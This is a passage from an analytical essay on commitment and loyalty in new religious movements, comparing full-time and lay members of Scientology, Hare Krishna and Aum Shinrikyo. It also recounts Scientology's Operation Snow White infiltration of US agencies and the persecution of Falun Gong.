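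Jediism also shows that a count of believers can be very misleading. In the 2001 census of England and Wales, 390,127 people gave their religion as Jedi after an email campaign, and in 2011 the number was 176,632. Most were presumably joking or protesting against the question, and their answer required no sacrifice. The organisations that teach Jediism are tiny by comparison. In 2016 the Charity Commission refused to register one of them, the Temple of the Jedi Order, as a religious charity.

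In the film *Kumaré* (2011), the followers did not know that their teacher was a fake. Vikram Gandhi, a filmmaker from New Jersey, grew his hair and beard, put on an Indian accent and moved to Arizona as a guru called Kumaré. He taught yoga poses and chants that he had made up, and gathered a core of about 14 students, some of whom confided in him about their marriages and health. He repeatedly told them that he was an illusion and that the real guru was inside them. After several months he shaved, dropped the accent and told them who he was. Some were angry and cut off contact, but most stayed friendly, and a few said that what they had learned still helped them.

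Gandhi directed the film, chose what to show and had no comparison group. His students had agreed to appear on camera, and he asked them for little beyond time and trust. Someone who had sold a house for Kumaré might have reacted very differently. The students also had reason to value improvements in their own lives, whoever had taught them. Still, the film suggests that people can keep a practice, and even some affection for the teacher, after learning that he made up the practice and his own identity.

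The Church of All Worlds shows that people can make sacrifices for a religion whose founders admit they invented it. The admission probably makes such sacrifices rarer, since none of Cusack's groups has a record like the Mormons' of people who lost homes or lives, but the size of the effect is unknown. Founders who admit invention tend to distrust authority and design groups that ask little of members, while founders who want total obedience have every reason to claim a revelation. To separate the effect of the admission from the effect of the group's demands, a researcher would need to compare groups that made the same demands and differed only in what members knew about the doctrine's origin. Nobody appears to have done this.

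## Full-time members and ordinary followers

Many new religions have a divide like the one Palmer found between ordinary Raëlians and the Structure. A small number of people devote their lives to the movement and depend on it for their living, while a larger number believe in it but keep an ordinary job and household. A membership total combines the two groups, so it doesn't accurately describe either. Scientology, the Hare Krishna movement and Aum Shinrikyo all separated the two groups clearly enough to compare them.

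| | Scientology | Hare Krishna movement | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time members | Perhaps 5,000 to 6,000 worldwide around 2000 | A few thousand in American temples in the 1970s, probably under 1,000 by the early 2000s | About 1,400 in 1995, about 250 in 2025 |
| Ordinary followers | About 55,000 American adults in 2001 and 25,000 in 2008 | Tens of thousands in the United States by the early 2000s | About 10,000 in 1995, about 1,350 in 2025 |
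| What full-time members gave up | Wages, outside careers and, later, having children | Possessions, outside careers and most private life | Property, jobs and contact with family |

### The Sea Organization and its customers

L. Ron Hubbard, an American science fiction writer, founded the Church of Scientology in the 1950s. Its public members buy courses and "auditing", a form of counselling in which they answer questions while holding the electrodes of an electrical meter. Some spend six-figure sums over the years, but they remain customers who can stop paying.

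In 1967 Hubbard created the Sea Organization to crew the ships he was then living on. It later moved ashore, and its members now manage the church and run its most advanced centres. They sign a billion-year pledge of service, which the church calls symbolic, and live in church housing on an allowance of about $50 a week. Since the 1980s, members who have children have had to leave.

The Church of Scientology claims millions of followers. The American Religious Identification Survey, in which adults named their own religion, produced the much lower figures in the table. It reached very few Scientologists, so the apparent halving between 2001 and 2008 is uncertain. Even so, the Sea Organization must be large relative to the number of ordinary followers it serves.

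Recruits come from the paying public, the staff of local churches and Scientologists' children. Jenna Miscavige Hill, a niece of the church's present leader, wrote in a memoir that she signed the billion-year contract at seven. Members who want to leave with permission may face months of questioning and then a bill for courses they took free while on staff. Those who leave without permission risk losing contact with every relative still in the church.

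Marc and Claire Headley, who had each joined at 16, left in 2005 and sued the church for forced labour, saying that they had worked more than 100 hours a week. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2012, finding that they had had many opportunities to leave and had stayed largely because they believed in the work and feared losing family and friends. The court did not consider this fear to be force, although it made leaving harder.

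The church publishes no turnover figures for the Sea Organization, and memoirs can't be used to calculate a rate, but they do show whom Hubbard trusted. He spent the six years before his death in 1986 in hiding, looked after by Pat and Annie Broeker, a Sea Organization couple. The Guardian's Office, a separate body of full-time staff, ran the church's covert operations in the 1970s. Money alone could buy access to Scientology's confidential scriptures, but not a place among Hubbard's caretakers or in the Guardian's Office.

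### Hare Krishna devotees leave the temple

A. C. Bhaktivedanta Swami Prabhupada, an elderly Indian teacher, founded the International Society for Krishna Consciousness in New York in 1966. His early American followers moved into temples and gave up their possessions, along with meat, alcohol, gambling and sex outside marriage. They rose before dawn and chanted a short prayer 1,728 times a day, which takes about two hours.

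Book sales and street donations supported the temples until that income fell sharply around 1980. By then many devotees had married and had children. The temples could no longer afford to feed the children, so parents took outside jobs and rented homes nearby. Barker reports that members of several once-communal movements, including this one, now mostly live in nuclear families and work outside the movement. Indian immigrants also came to worship at the American temples and eventually made up most of the congregation.

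The change moved people from one kind of membership to the other for reasons that had little to do with their faith. Many went on chanting and attending the temple for decades. There seems to be no count of how many stopped, so we can't use the change to calculate a retention rate like Barker's for the Unification Church.

Not all full-time devotees were reliable. Before he died in 1977, Prabhupada named eleven senior disciples to initiate new members, and by the end of 1987 six of them had left or lost their positions. One of the six, Kirtanananda Swami, led New Vrindaban, a large rural community in West Virginia. Its residents raised millions of dollars by selling caps and stickers with sports logos they had no right to use, and one devotee murdered two critics of the community. Kirtanananda later pleaded guilty to racketeering. Working full-time for the movement gave people the opportunity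 to commit such crimes, but the great majority of temple residents elsewhere did not commit them.

### Aum Shinrikyo from yoga to murder

Shoko Asahara, born Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind yoga instructor when he started the group that became Aum Shinrikyo. His teaching mixed Buddhist and Hindu practice with prophecies of nuclear war. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (公安調査庁) has monitored Aum and its successors since 2000. The chronology below comes mainly from the agency's *オウム真理教* ("Aum Shinrikyo"), with some details from the later trials.

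| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1984 | Asahara starts a small yoga group in Tokyo |
| March 1986 | He publishes a book that promises readers supernatural powers |
| July 1987 | He renames the group Aum Shinrikyo, or "supreme truth" |
| September 1988 | A follower dies during harsh training, and the leaders hide the death |
| February 1989 | Members kill a follower who knew of it and wanted to leave |
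| August 1989 | Tokyo's government recognises Aum as a religious corporation |
| November 1989 | Members murder Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for followers' families, with his wife and baby son |
| February 1990 | Asahara and 24 followers stand for parliament and all lose; he blames a state conspiracy |
| April 1990 | He tells senior followers that Aum must arm itself |
| January to July 1994 | Members kill two more followers and try to kill another lawyer |
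| June 1994 | Members release sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people |
| December 1994 to January 1995 | They attack three supposed enemies with another nerve agent, killing one |
| February 1995 | They abduct a notary's office manager, who dies in captivity |
| 20 March 1995 | They release sarin on five Tokyo underground trains, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800 |

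The first deliberate killing came five years after the yoga group began, and the Tokyo attack came six years after that. The murders began before the election defeat, so that humiliation can't have started the violence. Members killed the first victim because he might have revealed an earlier death, and each later crime gave those involved another secret to protect.

By March 1995 Aum had about 1,400 ordained members, or renunciants, and about 10,000 lay followers in Japan. Lay followers attended yoga sessions and seminars and could decide later to renounce the world. Renunciants handed over their property, cut ties with their families and lived in Aum's buildings, many of them in a complex at the foot of Mount Fuji. According to TRT World's *Japan cult leader behind Tokyo gas attack, followers are executed* (2018), Aum's members included graduates of some of Japan's most elite universities.

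Of the five men who released the sarin in Tokyo, three had trained in physics or applied physics and one was a heart surgeon. None of them had joined to hurt anyone. Kenichi Hirose, a physics student, read Asahara's books in 1988 and had an experience he took to be mystical. The following year he became a renunciant instead of taking a research job at a large company. Ikuo Hayashi, the surgeon, had been looking for an explanation of death that he could not find in medicine, and he joined in 1990 with his wife and children.

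Once such people had renounced their careers, the leaders decided how to use their skills. According to Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, Asahara's most advanced teaching required followers to do as he directed, and when he ordered a killing he used the word *poa*. The term comes from Tibetan Buddhism, where it refers to guiding a dying person's consciousness to a better rebirth, so Aum members could see murder as a kindness to the victim. Several defendants said at their trials that they saw their orders as tests of faith and were afraid to refuse. They had an obvious motive to say this, but they had mostly stopped defending Asahara.

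Tomomasa Nakagawa, a young doctor, went from joining the group to murder in less than two years. He joined as a medical student in early 1988 and gave up his career to become a renunciant at the end of August 1989. He took about three times as long to make that decision as Kendall Myers took to agree to spy. About two months after becoming a renunciant, he took part in the murder of the Sakamoto family, in which he killed a child.

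Only a small share of Aum's full-time members, the renunciants, knew about the worst crimes. Prosecutors charged nearly 200 people, including some accused of minor offences, and in 2018 Japan executed Asahara and 12 others. Even if every defendant had been a renunciant, six in seven renunciants would have faced no charge. Lay followers had given up less than renunciants, but their outside jobs sometimes made them more useful for secret work. In late 1994, serving soldiers who belonged to Aum helped members break into a defence company's research centre in Hiroshima.

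### What the renunciants did after the arrests

Police raided Aum's buildings two days after the Tokyo attack and arrested Asahara that May. Some of his closest followers turned against him quickly. Hayashi confessed within weeks and received a life sentence rather than death, partly because his confession had helped the police. Hirose and Nakagawa later expressed remorse too. Tomomitsu Niimi, who had taken part in many of the killings, still professed devotion to Asahara in court.

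Most of Aum's ordinary members left. Membership fell from 11,400 at the time of the attack to about 1,000, then rose to about 1,650, according to figures in 公安調査庁's *危険な体質を堅持しつつ、組織防衛を図るオウム真理教*. Those who stayed now belong mainly to three groups. The largest is Aleph. The others are a faction around a former Aleph leader named Yamada, which keeps some distance from Aleph, and Hikari no Wa, which the former Aum spokesman Fumihiro Joyu founded in 2007.

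公安調査庁's *オウム真理教の危険性* gives the newest detailed count, about 250 ordained and 1,350 lay members at the end of February 2025. An earlier official count, in 法務省's *教団の現状*, was 250 ordained and 1,400 lay members, so the recent decline appears to be among lay members, though these figures are rounded.

These figures allow a rough comparison of how many full-time members and ordinary followers stayed. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (公安調査庁) reported that in 2022 most ordained members of Aleph and the Yamada faction, and all those of Hikari no Wa, had belonged since before the Tokyo attack. If between half and all of the 250 current ordained members were already renunciants in 1995, 9% to 18% of the 1,400 renunciants from that time are still ordained 30 years later.

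The upper limit on retention is lower for lay followers. Two-fifths of all members in 2024 were under 40, so they were no older than ten in 1995. Of the roughly 960 older members, perhaps 250 are ordained. Even if the remaining 710 had all been lay followers in 1995, they would be about 7% of the original 10,000. The true figure must be lower, since The Japan Times (2025) reports that more than 860 people joined the successor groups in the decade through 2023, and some of them were over 40.

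So renunciants seem to have stayed at a higher rate than lay followers, but at least four in five of them have left, gone to prison or died. Some of today's renunciants may also have been lay followers in 1995, which would narrow the gap. The counts are estimates. 公安調査庁's *再発防止処分請求について* (2025) notes that Aleph has left some members out of its compulsory reports since November 2021, and the agency that does the counting also argues for continued surveillance.

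The agency and the groups disagree about what the remaining members believe. An unnamed investigator told the Taipei Times (2018) that some followers would act if they heard that Asahara wanted to bring down Japan. Nobody has tested that claim, and the groups deny any such tie to Asahara. Hikari no Wa says it has rejected him, but the agency calls this a pretence.

The two sides also dispute who runs Aleph. 公安調査庁's *危険な体質を保持するオウム真理教* says that Asahara's second son has directed Aleph since about 2014 and has hidden his position from everyone except its leaders and some ordained members. If so, Aleph still reserves its main secret for full-time members. The son says he does not believe in Aum and has never belonged to Aleph, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求 9回目 報告事項に金品受け取りの仕組みを追加* (2026) reports that the commission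 that rules on such cases sided with the agency in September 2026.

### Does full-time life create loyalty or select for it?

Full-time members are more committed on average than lay followers. Living in the movement may have made them so, as Zablocki's theory suggests, or the most committed followers may have been the ones who moved in. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same difference.

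Children raised in these movements are a better test because they lived the full-time life without choosing it. According to Barker, the first generation of Hare Krishna children often left, as did those in the Unification Church. This favours selection, the idea that full-time members were more committed to begin with. But many of the Hare Krishna children had suffered in the movement's boarding schools, and they might have stayed if adults had treated them well.

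The devotees who moved out of the temples in the 1980s support the same conclusion. Many kept the faith after losing the daily schedule and constant company. However, those who drifted away left less evidence, and those who kept the faith had already spent years in temples, which may have shaped them permanently.

Aum supplies the best evidence on the other side. Nothing in Hirose's or Hayashi's earlier life suggested that they would attack commuters, so selecting keen believers can't by itself explain what they did. Their remorse after arrest also suggests that their obedience had depended partly on being in Asahara's circle. Still, the leaders chose them from 1,400 renunciants and presumably avoided anyone who seemed likely to refuse. Niimi stayed devoted after his arrest on the same charges, so the change of surroundings did not affect everyone alike.

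Selection probably determines most of who becomes a full-time member, and full-time life then probably widens what those members are willing to do. Nakagawa's case fits this account because he received an order after two months, which is little time to build loyalty in someone who wasn't already devoted.

A stronger test would compare people who joined with similar people who wanted to join but were turned away. The Sea Organization has long refused applicants who have ever taken LSD, a rule that has little to do with how much they want to join. If rejected applicants were just as loyal to Scientology ten years later as those who got in, selection would explain nearly all of the difference in loyalty between full-time members and ordinary followers. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

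### What full-time members cost a movement

Full-time members work for very little pay, and Aum used them to staff some of its 20 businesses, including computer shops and restaurants. But a movement that takes over people's whole lives also becomes responsible for their needs. Barker describes converts who worked for decades with little or no pay and reached old age in severe financial difficulty, without pensions or insurance. A member of a Buddhist order in Britain calculated that, on current trends, the average age of its members would be about 75 in 30 years. Few of them had children, so the order has to recruit outsiders to survive.

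Members' children can cost a movement still more. Hare Krishna parents sent their children to the movement's boarding schools partly so they could keep working for the temples. In 2000, former pupils sued over the abuse they suffered there. Several of the movement's American organisations filed for bankruptcy, and the eventual settlement was about $9.5 million.

Full-time members who leave can reveal things that ordinary followers would not have seen. Kazuaki Okazaki helped kill the Sakamoto family in November 1989 and ran away from Aum about three months later. He sent the police an anonymous letter with a map showing where the baby was buried, and Asahara paid him several million yen to keep quiet. The police searched and found nothing, so the crime stayed unsolved until 1995. Former senior officials of Scientology's Sea Organization told a Florida newspaper in 2009 that the church's leader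 beat his subordinates, which the church denied.

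## Believers as infiltrators: Scientology's Operation Snow White

In the mid-1970s, committed Scientologists took ordinary jobs in American government offices and copied files there for their church. They are among the closest parallels to Kendall Myers in any new religious movement, because they had to hide their loyalty from their coworkers.

The main source on the infiltrators is the *Stipulation of Evidence*, a statement of nearly 300 pages that nine defendants accepted in October 1979 as the government's uncontested evidence. Much of it relies on the account of Michael Meisner, a church official who had changed sides and agreed to plead guilty. He had reason to please the prosecutors, but letters the FBI seized from the church's files support him on most of the important points.

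### The Guardian's Office and its aims

L. Ron Hubbard set up the Guardian's Office in 1966 to protect Scientology and enforce his policies. By the 1970s Jane Kember ran it from East Grinstead in England and reported to Hubbard's wife, Mary Sue, who reported to him. The office had its American headquarters in Los Angeles and branches in Washington and some thirty other cities. Its Information Bureau handled covert work. Duke Snider, the official who recruited Meisner, told him that the bureau found Scientology's enemies and made them harmless, using methods that included infiltration and theft.

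Operation Snow White began in 1973 as a plan to remove what Hubbard considered false reports about himself and Scientology from government files around the world. According to *Operation Snow White*, an online list of its projects, the aim was to let Hubbard and his ship visit all Western nations "without threat". The plan first called for legal methods, but someone later deleted the word "legally".

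In October 1974 Kember ordered agents into the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, to take its files on Scientology. The church was fighting the IRS over tax exemption, and requests under the Freedom of Information Act were slow and let the agency choose what to withhold. Writers now tend to use the name Snow White for all the thefts that followed.

These agents were defending their own church, whereas Myers served a foreign government. A believer who thought Scientology offered the only way to save humanity could regard stealing a tax file as self-defence.

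### How the office chose and supervised its agents

Meisner was a student at the University of Illinois when a friend introduced him to Scientology in November 1970. Two months later he left the university to supervise courses for the church full-time. Snider recruited him for the Guardian's Office in May 1973, and he spent that summer and autumn learning to file reports, follow people and run covert agents. In January 1974, when he was about 24, he took charge of all covert work in Washington.

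In the late summer of 1974 Cindy Raymond, an official in Los Angeles, told Meisner to recruit a loyal Scientologist to infiltrate the IRS. He and his deputy, Mitchell Hermann, interviewed candidates for several weeks and found nobody suitable, so Raymond chose Gerald Wolfe and sent him to Washington. The IRS hired Wolfe as a clerk-typist on 18 November.

Wolfe made no progress in his first month. Malicious Life, a podcast about the history of computer security, recounts how Meisner and Hermann entered the building one evening in December and took a file to show him how easy it was. Wolfe began entering a tax lawyer's office at the end of that month. He had been loyal enough to go to Washington, but he needed a demonstration before he would steal.

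After that he steadily copied files on the agency's own machines and handed them to Meisner, at one stage during weekly meetings in a pool hall. Meisner summarised each batch for Los Angeles and sent Mary Sue Hubbard a copy. Hermann estimated that by early 1976 the thefts had produced a stack of paper 10 to 12 feet high.

The supervisors were affectionate as well as demanding. When Kember received a report that her order had been carried out in full, she thanked its author for his "excellent compliance" and signed off with "Much love, Jane". Hermann recommended Meisner for an award. Superiors could also order agents to undergo auditing, so the same organisation oversaw both their work and their spiritual progress.

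In December 1975 Kember approved a second order, for an "early warning system" against lawsuits and subpoenas aimed at the Hubbards. Sharon Thomas, who already worked at the Coast Guard, moved to the Justice Department office that handled Scientology's information requests. Within a month she was taking documents from a lawyer's room.

| Agent | Where | Known period of covert work | What happened afterwards |
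|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald Wolfe | IRS | November 1974 to June 1976, 19 months | Lied to a grand jury for the church; convicted in 1977 and 1979 |
| Michael Meisner | Ran the Washington agents and joined in burglaries | January 1974 to June 1976, 29 months | Hid for a year, then cooperated with prosecutors |
| Sharon Thomas | Coast Guard, then Justice Department | January 1975 to at least October 1976, 21 months | Convicted in 1979 |
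| Nancy Douglass | Drug Enforcement Administration | Start unknown; still active in October 1976 | Not among the eleven people charged |
| June Byrne | American Medical Association, Washington | Late 1974 to 1975 | Moved to a Florida newspaper after the association detected her |

Byrne's case comes from the prosecutors' sentencing memorandum, excerpted at length in *US Department of Justice Scathing Takedown of Scientology* on Mike Rinder's Blog. Rinder was a senior church official before he became a critic. In the memorandum, the prosecutors argue for heavy punishment, so it is less neutral than the stipulation, but they cite the church's own papers for most of their claims.

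Some of those papers concern attacks on individuals. In March 1976 Thomas drove Gabriel Cazares, the mayor of Clearwater, Florida, who had criticized the church, around Washington and pretended to run over Meisner, who was posing as a pedestrian. A church official then wrote that the mayor's political days should be over. That spring, senior members also planned to make it look as if Paulette Cooper, a journalist who had written a critical book, had threatened officials, so that she would be sent to prison or a mental institution. A similar scheme had already got her indicted in 1973 for bomb threats she had not made.

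### Wolfe before the grand jury

The operation began to fail on 11 June 1976, when FBI agents confronted Wolfe and Meisner in Washington's federal courthouse. The two men had signed in with forged IRS cards. It was their third visit, and on the first two they had got into a prosecutor's office. Meisner left for Los Angeles the next day, and the FBI arrested Wolfe on 30 June.

Wolfe kept to the story the Guardian's Office had prepared, that a man he knew only as John Foster had been teaching him legal research in the courthouse library. In May 1977 he pleaded guilty to misusing a government seal, and on 10 June a judge gave him probation and 100 hours of community service. Prosecutors called him before a grand jury that afternoon. Asked under oath whether he knew Foster, who was really Meisner, by any other name, he replied, "No. I didn't."

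His conduct fits Zablocki's idea of a deployable agent, who obeys when nobody is watching. But church officials questioned him immediately afterwards and sent a transcript to Los Angeles, so he knew he would have to account for himself. He may also have been protecting himself, since the truth would have exposed him to far more serious charges than the one he had just settled. Even so, he chose to risk a perjury charge rather than seek a deal to testify, which he had worried aloud that prosecutors would offer him.

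### Meisner's year in hiding

Meisner hid for a year before he gave himself up. After a court issued a warrant for his arrest in August 1976, he moved between motels and rented flats in Los Angeles under false names, and the Guardian's Office paid. A memo told Meisner, who was in his mid-twenties, to shave his head, have a tooth capped and dress like "an aging guy wanting to look hip". His superiors debated what he should eventually tell the FBI. Mary Sue Hubbard suggested he claim that he had organised the burglaries on his own because he was jealous that his wife was getting more done for the church than he was.

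For months he cooperated. He spent his days in libraries gathering material for one of the cover stories, planned new covert projects, and had auditing three times a week. Snider visited him in late October and reported that he was "not a traitor". At that stage his complaints were practical. He worried about his wife and parents, and nobody told him what was happening.

By April 1977 he was tired of waiting. He wanted to go back to Washington, surrender and make the government prove its case at trial. He set a deadline of 30 April for leaving. On 29 April Henning Heldt, who headed the Guardian's Office in the United States, had him put under guard. Two days later he refused to move to another flat, so guards handcuffed and gagged him, dragged him to a car and held him on the floor with their feet. A letter from one of the defendants confirms this account.

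Meisner decided within days that he had better cooperate. At the end of May he escaped his only guard by taxi and took a bus to Las Vegas. He could have called the FBI from there, but the next day he called the Guardian's Office. By his own account, he was still committed to Scientology and wanted time to think. Heldt promised to meet him that evening if he came back, and he did. Over dinner, Heldt told him to think of his guards as friends.

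In mid-June he decided to leave, and he pretended to be content until the guards stopped staying overnight. At six in the morning on 20 June he took two buses to a bowling alley and called a federal prosecutor. He gave the operator Wolfe's name because he feared the church had an agent in the prosecutor's office. He then agreed to plead guilty to a conspiracy charge that carried up to five years in prison.

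According to the stipulation, Meisner was planning to fight the charges in court when the guards seized him, and he decided to help the government about six weeks later. The confinement was meant to keep him loyal, but it was probably the main reason he became a witness. AP's *5 Scientologists sent to prison by federal judge* (1979) instead describes the church leaders as having conspired to kidnap an official who had already decided to help expose the crimes.

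Meisner's defection fits poorly with the view that controlling people's surroundings makes them loyal. The office controlled where he lived, whom he saw and what he knew, and his loyalty declined as the control became tighter. Zablocki's version of the theory fits the case better because he expects indoctrination to replace surveillance, so the need for guards would be a sign that indoctrination had failed with Meisner. The view that people stay because of their ties and what they would lose by leaving explains why he returned from Las Vegas, since his wife, his friends and his whole working life were inside the church. It also suggests why he finally left. Facing a prison term, he complained that nobody was really looking out for his welfare.

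His superiors continued to misjudge him. The day after he disappeared, Mary Sue Hubbard guessed that he had gone somewhere with a good library to prepare his defence. A letter from him, sent after he had surrendered and postmarked San Francisco, seemed to confirm her guess. She did not suggest planning for the chance that he would "turn traitor" until 3 July.

### The raids and the eleven convictions

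FBI agents searched the church's premises in Los Angeles and Washington a few days later. They found the orders, the summaries and many of the stolen documents, along with lock picks and bugging equipment. Myers usually carried information out in his head, but the Guardian's Office had trained its staff to label, copy and file everything. Its leaders used these records to supervise distant agents, and prosecutors later used them as evidence to convict the leaders.

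Judge Richey's *Memorandum Opinion* records that a grand jury indicted eleven people on 28 counts in August 1978, and that he found nine of them guilty in October 1979 on evidence both sides had agreed to. The nine had accepted a trial without witnesses, although some accounts, including Rinder's, wrongly say they pleaded guilty. This kind of trial allowed them to argue on appeal that the searches were illegal, but a federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1981.

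*Harsh Penalties Urged In Scientology Case* (Kiernan, 1979) reported that prosecutors asked for the maximum penalties before sentencing. Mary Sue Hubbard received five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The four other leaders sentenced that day each received four or five years and the same fine. The judge sentenced four more defendants, including Wolfe and Thomas, soon afterwards. The last two of the eleven, Kember and her deputy Morris Budlong, fought extradition from England. *Scientologists Convicted* (The San Diego Union-Tribune, 1980) reported that a jury convicted them in November 1980 of aiding and abetting burglaries.

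Prosecutors named Hubbard as a co-conspirator but never charged him. None of the nine testified against him to save themselves, although he was presumably the person the government most wanted to convict. The St. Petersburg Times (1980) noted that the church treated the nine as martyrs, so they kept a standing among fellow believers that they would have lost by testifying.

### Where the 5,000 agents come from

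Popular accounts often say that Scientology infiltrated 136 organisations with up to 5,000 agents. Those who repeat the figures seldom cite a document or explain who counted. Malicious Life also gives no source for calling Snow White the largest known infiltration of the American government. The origin of both numbers is unclear, but the surviving evidence allows a rough check on them.

Targets are the easiest thing to count but the least informative, because a plan could name many bodies without placing an agent in any of them. *Operation Snow White* lists 29 projects covering 17 countries, Interpol and other international bodies. Seven of the 29 were complaints to the United Nations or to European human rights authorities. The Danish project required only that the church stop false files from appearing, because the Guardian's Office thought it had Denmark under control.

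Many plans also failed or changed. In November 1973, Kember ordered her staff to get Interpol's files in Washington, but an official admitted in May 1975 that the work had not begun. The early warning order called for an agent in the United States Attorney's office in Washington, but Meisner suggested the Justice Department instead, and Thomas went there. A list of planned placements would include both offices, although she worked in only one.

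The number of proven agents is far smaller. Prosecutors identified seven, three in federal agencies (Wolfe, Thomas and Douglass) and four women whom the church placed at the American Medical Association. An eighth, Valerie Ross, identified herself when she later told the journalist Tony Ortega that she had copied documents while working as a typist at the FBI. There were certainly others, since the early warning order refers to existing agents in two California prosecutors' offices. But the indictment named only 34 people, including Hubbard and 22 others whom the grand jury did not charge, and many of the 34 were managers.

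A total of 5,000 agents is very hard to believe. It would nearly equal the whole Sea Organization around the year 2000. It would also mean about 160 agents for each American city with a Guardian's Office branch, yet in Washington, where the church most wanted information, two officials searched for weeks without finding one suitable person. Perhaps somebody counted everyone who worked for the office, or every Scientologist who ever did it a favour. Either group would be much larger than the number of people living under cover.

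The figure of 136 organisations is less implausible, because a few people can enter many buildings. One of the seized letters lists at least eleven places that Meisner had entered illegally, including the Treasury, the Labor Department and two private law firms. But burglary takes much less sustained loyalty than holding a job for years under false pretences.

Suspicion has also inflated the count of infiltrators. MuckRock's *A tip about Scientology infiltrators led DEA to change their hiring practices* describes an FBI memo about a man who reported that several computer contractors at the Drug Enforcement Administration were Scientologists. The agency tightened its background checks, but nobody established that the contractors were Scientologists, let alone working for the church, and they may have taken the jobs just because they needed night work.

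### Snow White and the five tests

Meisner gave up his degree two months after encountering Scientology, which is faster than anything Myers did. But two and a half years passed between his first contact and his recruitment for covert work, compared with about six months for Myers. The church had time to watch Meisner before trusting him. It had not watched the outsiders it met at introductory courses in this way, and there is no sign that it used them as agents.

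None of the known agents served for close to 30 years. This is weaker evidence against lasting loyalty than it seems, because the FBI ended Wolfe's service after 19 months and he was still obeying orders a year later. The operation was also much cruder than Cuba's. Myers never had to break into a colleague's office with a forged card, and agents who do this repeatedly will probably be caught within a few years, however devoted they are.

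The Scientologists accepted a serious risk of prison, and several leaders served time. They also managed to sustain the deception. Wolfe worked among tax officials for a year and a half and was exposed by the forged card. But as a clerk-typist, he faced nothing like the repeated security investigations that Myers passed.

The evidence is weakest on isolation, because the case doesn't show whether such a doctrine can keep an agent loyal without any contact with the group. Wolfe saw Meisner every week, Washington had an office of fellow believers, and Meisner's wife had joined the Guardian's Office with him. Even in hiding, Meisner met Raymond about twice a week, though he was more alone that year than Myers ever seems to have been, since Myers had his wife at home.

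### Two Korean comparisons

Members of Shincheonji, a South Korean movement that Lee Man-hee founded in 1984, have practised a milder kind of infiltration. Some of them, known as "harvesters", joined Protestant congregations without revealing their affiliation, made friends there, and invited promising people to Bible classes without naming the sponsor. The practice is well established, and former members have described it in detail. Claims that harvesters took over whole congregations are harder to verify, and there is no reliable count of harvesters. Many churches put up notices barring Shincheonji members, and frightened pastors may have suspected more infiltration than there was.

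Harvesters had to pass as ordinary Protestants for months, which takes patience and some skill. But the beliefs they pretended to hold were fairly close to their own, they could return to their own meetings, and they risked embarrassment rather than prison if discovered. Their example shows that a young movement can persuade ordinary members to keep up a deception, but not that those members would take the risks Wolfe took.

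The other case rests on allegations. In 2025 South Korean special prosecutors investigated whether the Unification Church had enrolled large numbers of its members in the conservative People Power Party to influence its leadership election. They compared the party's records with a church list of about 1.2 million names and reportedly found about 110,000 on both. The party replied that about one in ten South Koreans was a member. At that rate, 1.2 million people chosen at random would include about 120,000 party members, so the overlap is no evidence of organised enrolment. Prosecutors later charged church leaders, and the church denied organising any enrolment. Written instructions, or a burst of applications from church members shortly before the party's deadline, would be much better evidence. Even if a court accepted the charge in full, members may only have signed a party form at a pastor's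 request, which takes a few minutes and need not involve secrecy.

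## Loyalty under state persecution: Falun Gong since 1999

Followers of Falun Gong in China have risked torture, labour camps and long sentences, sometimes just for keeping the movement's books at home, whereas the Scientologists who copied government files risked a public trial and a few years in prison. Li Hongzhi began teaching in public in May 1992, just over seven years before the government banned the movement in July 1999, so nearly every adult believer at the time of the ban was a convert.

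### From park exercises to a ban

Falun Gong consists of five slow exercises, including a seated meditation, and the teachings in Li's books and lectures. Li presented it as a form of qigong, the Chinese tradition of breathing and movement exercises that tens of millions of people then practised for their health. *Falun Gong* (Cook, 2017), a report for the American organisation Freedom House, describes how Li toured China for two years under the state qigong association. State media praised the practice, and in 1995 he lectured at the Chinese embassy in Paris at the government's invitation. Volunteers then taught the exercises for free in parks, so newcomers could easily join or stop.

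Relations with the state worsened in 1996, when the qigong association called for Communist Party branches among Li's followers and Li left the association. State presses stopped publishing his books, but according to Human Rights Watch this did not slow the movement's growth. In April 1999 police in Tianjin beat and arrested several dozen practitioners. On 25 April a crowd stood quietly outside Zhongnanhai, the walled compound in Beijing where China's leaders work, to ask for an end to such treatment. Cook puts the crowd at over 10,000, while Tong (2002), in *Anatomy of Regime Repression in China*, gives over 18,000.

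Premier Zhu Rongji met the crowd's representatives, and everyone went home that evening. Tong writes that Jiang Zemin, who led the Party and the state, had hardly heard of Falun Gong before that day. Jiang was alarmed that it could assemble so many disciplined people without warning, and he pressed for its suppression. The government announced the ban on 22 July.

### Between 2 million and 100 million followers

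Falun Gong had no membership list, and estimates of its following in China in 1999 differ by a factor of 50.

| Followers in China | Source | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | The Party's newspaper, August 1999 | The government had just banned the movement and wanted it to look small |
| 2.3 million | The committee that planned the ban | It comes from an unofficial insider account, and police may have missed casual practitioners |
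| 40 million | An official newspaper in Guangdong, March 1999 | Nobody has explained how officials counted |
| At least 70 million | Government sources and foreign journalists before the ban | Journalists could not check it |
| 70 to 100 million | Falun Gong sources | A larger following made the ban look more unjust |

Tong collects the three lowest figures and Cook the fourth. The official estimate fell by 95% between March and August. This drop can't be due to people quitting out of fear, because the committee was already using the estimate of 2.3 million before the ban. The higher figures may include anyone who had tried the exercises for back pain, while the lower ones may include only people whom the police regarded as committed.

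The number of Party members who renounced Falun Gong, which Tong puts at over 300,000, allows a rough check on estimates of the total number of practitioners. About one Chinese person in 20 belonged to the Party, so if members took up the practice at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 6 million practitioners in all. The total would be higher if some Party members concealed their practice, and lower if the Party's many retired officials were especially keen on the exercises. The check suggests that 2 million is low, and that 100 million is plausible only if a great many Party members practised undetected.

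### Suffering as progress, and the duty to speak

Li's teaching on karma is the part of his doctrine that matters most for endurance. He teaches that wrongdoing leaves a black substance in a person's body, and that patient suffering turns it into a white substance, virtue. He also teaches that someone who hits you without cause gives you some of his own virtue. A follower who accepts this can see a beating by a policeman as spiritual progress for himself and a loss for the policeman. Li was teaching this years before the ban, so he did not invent it to console prisoners.

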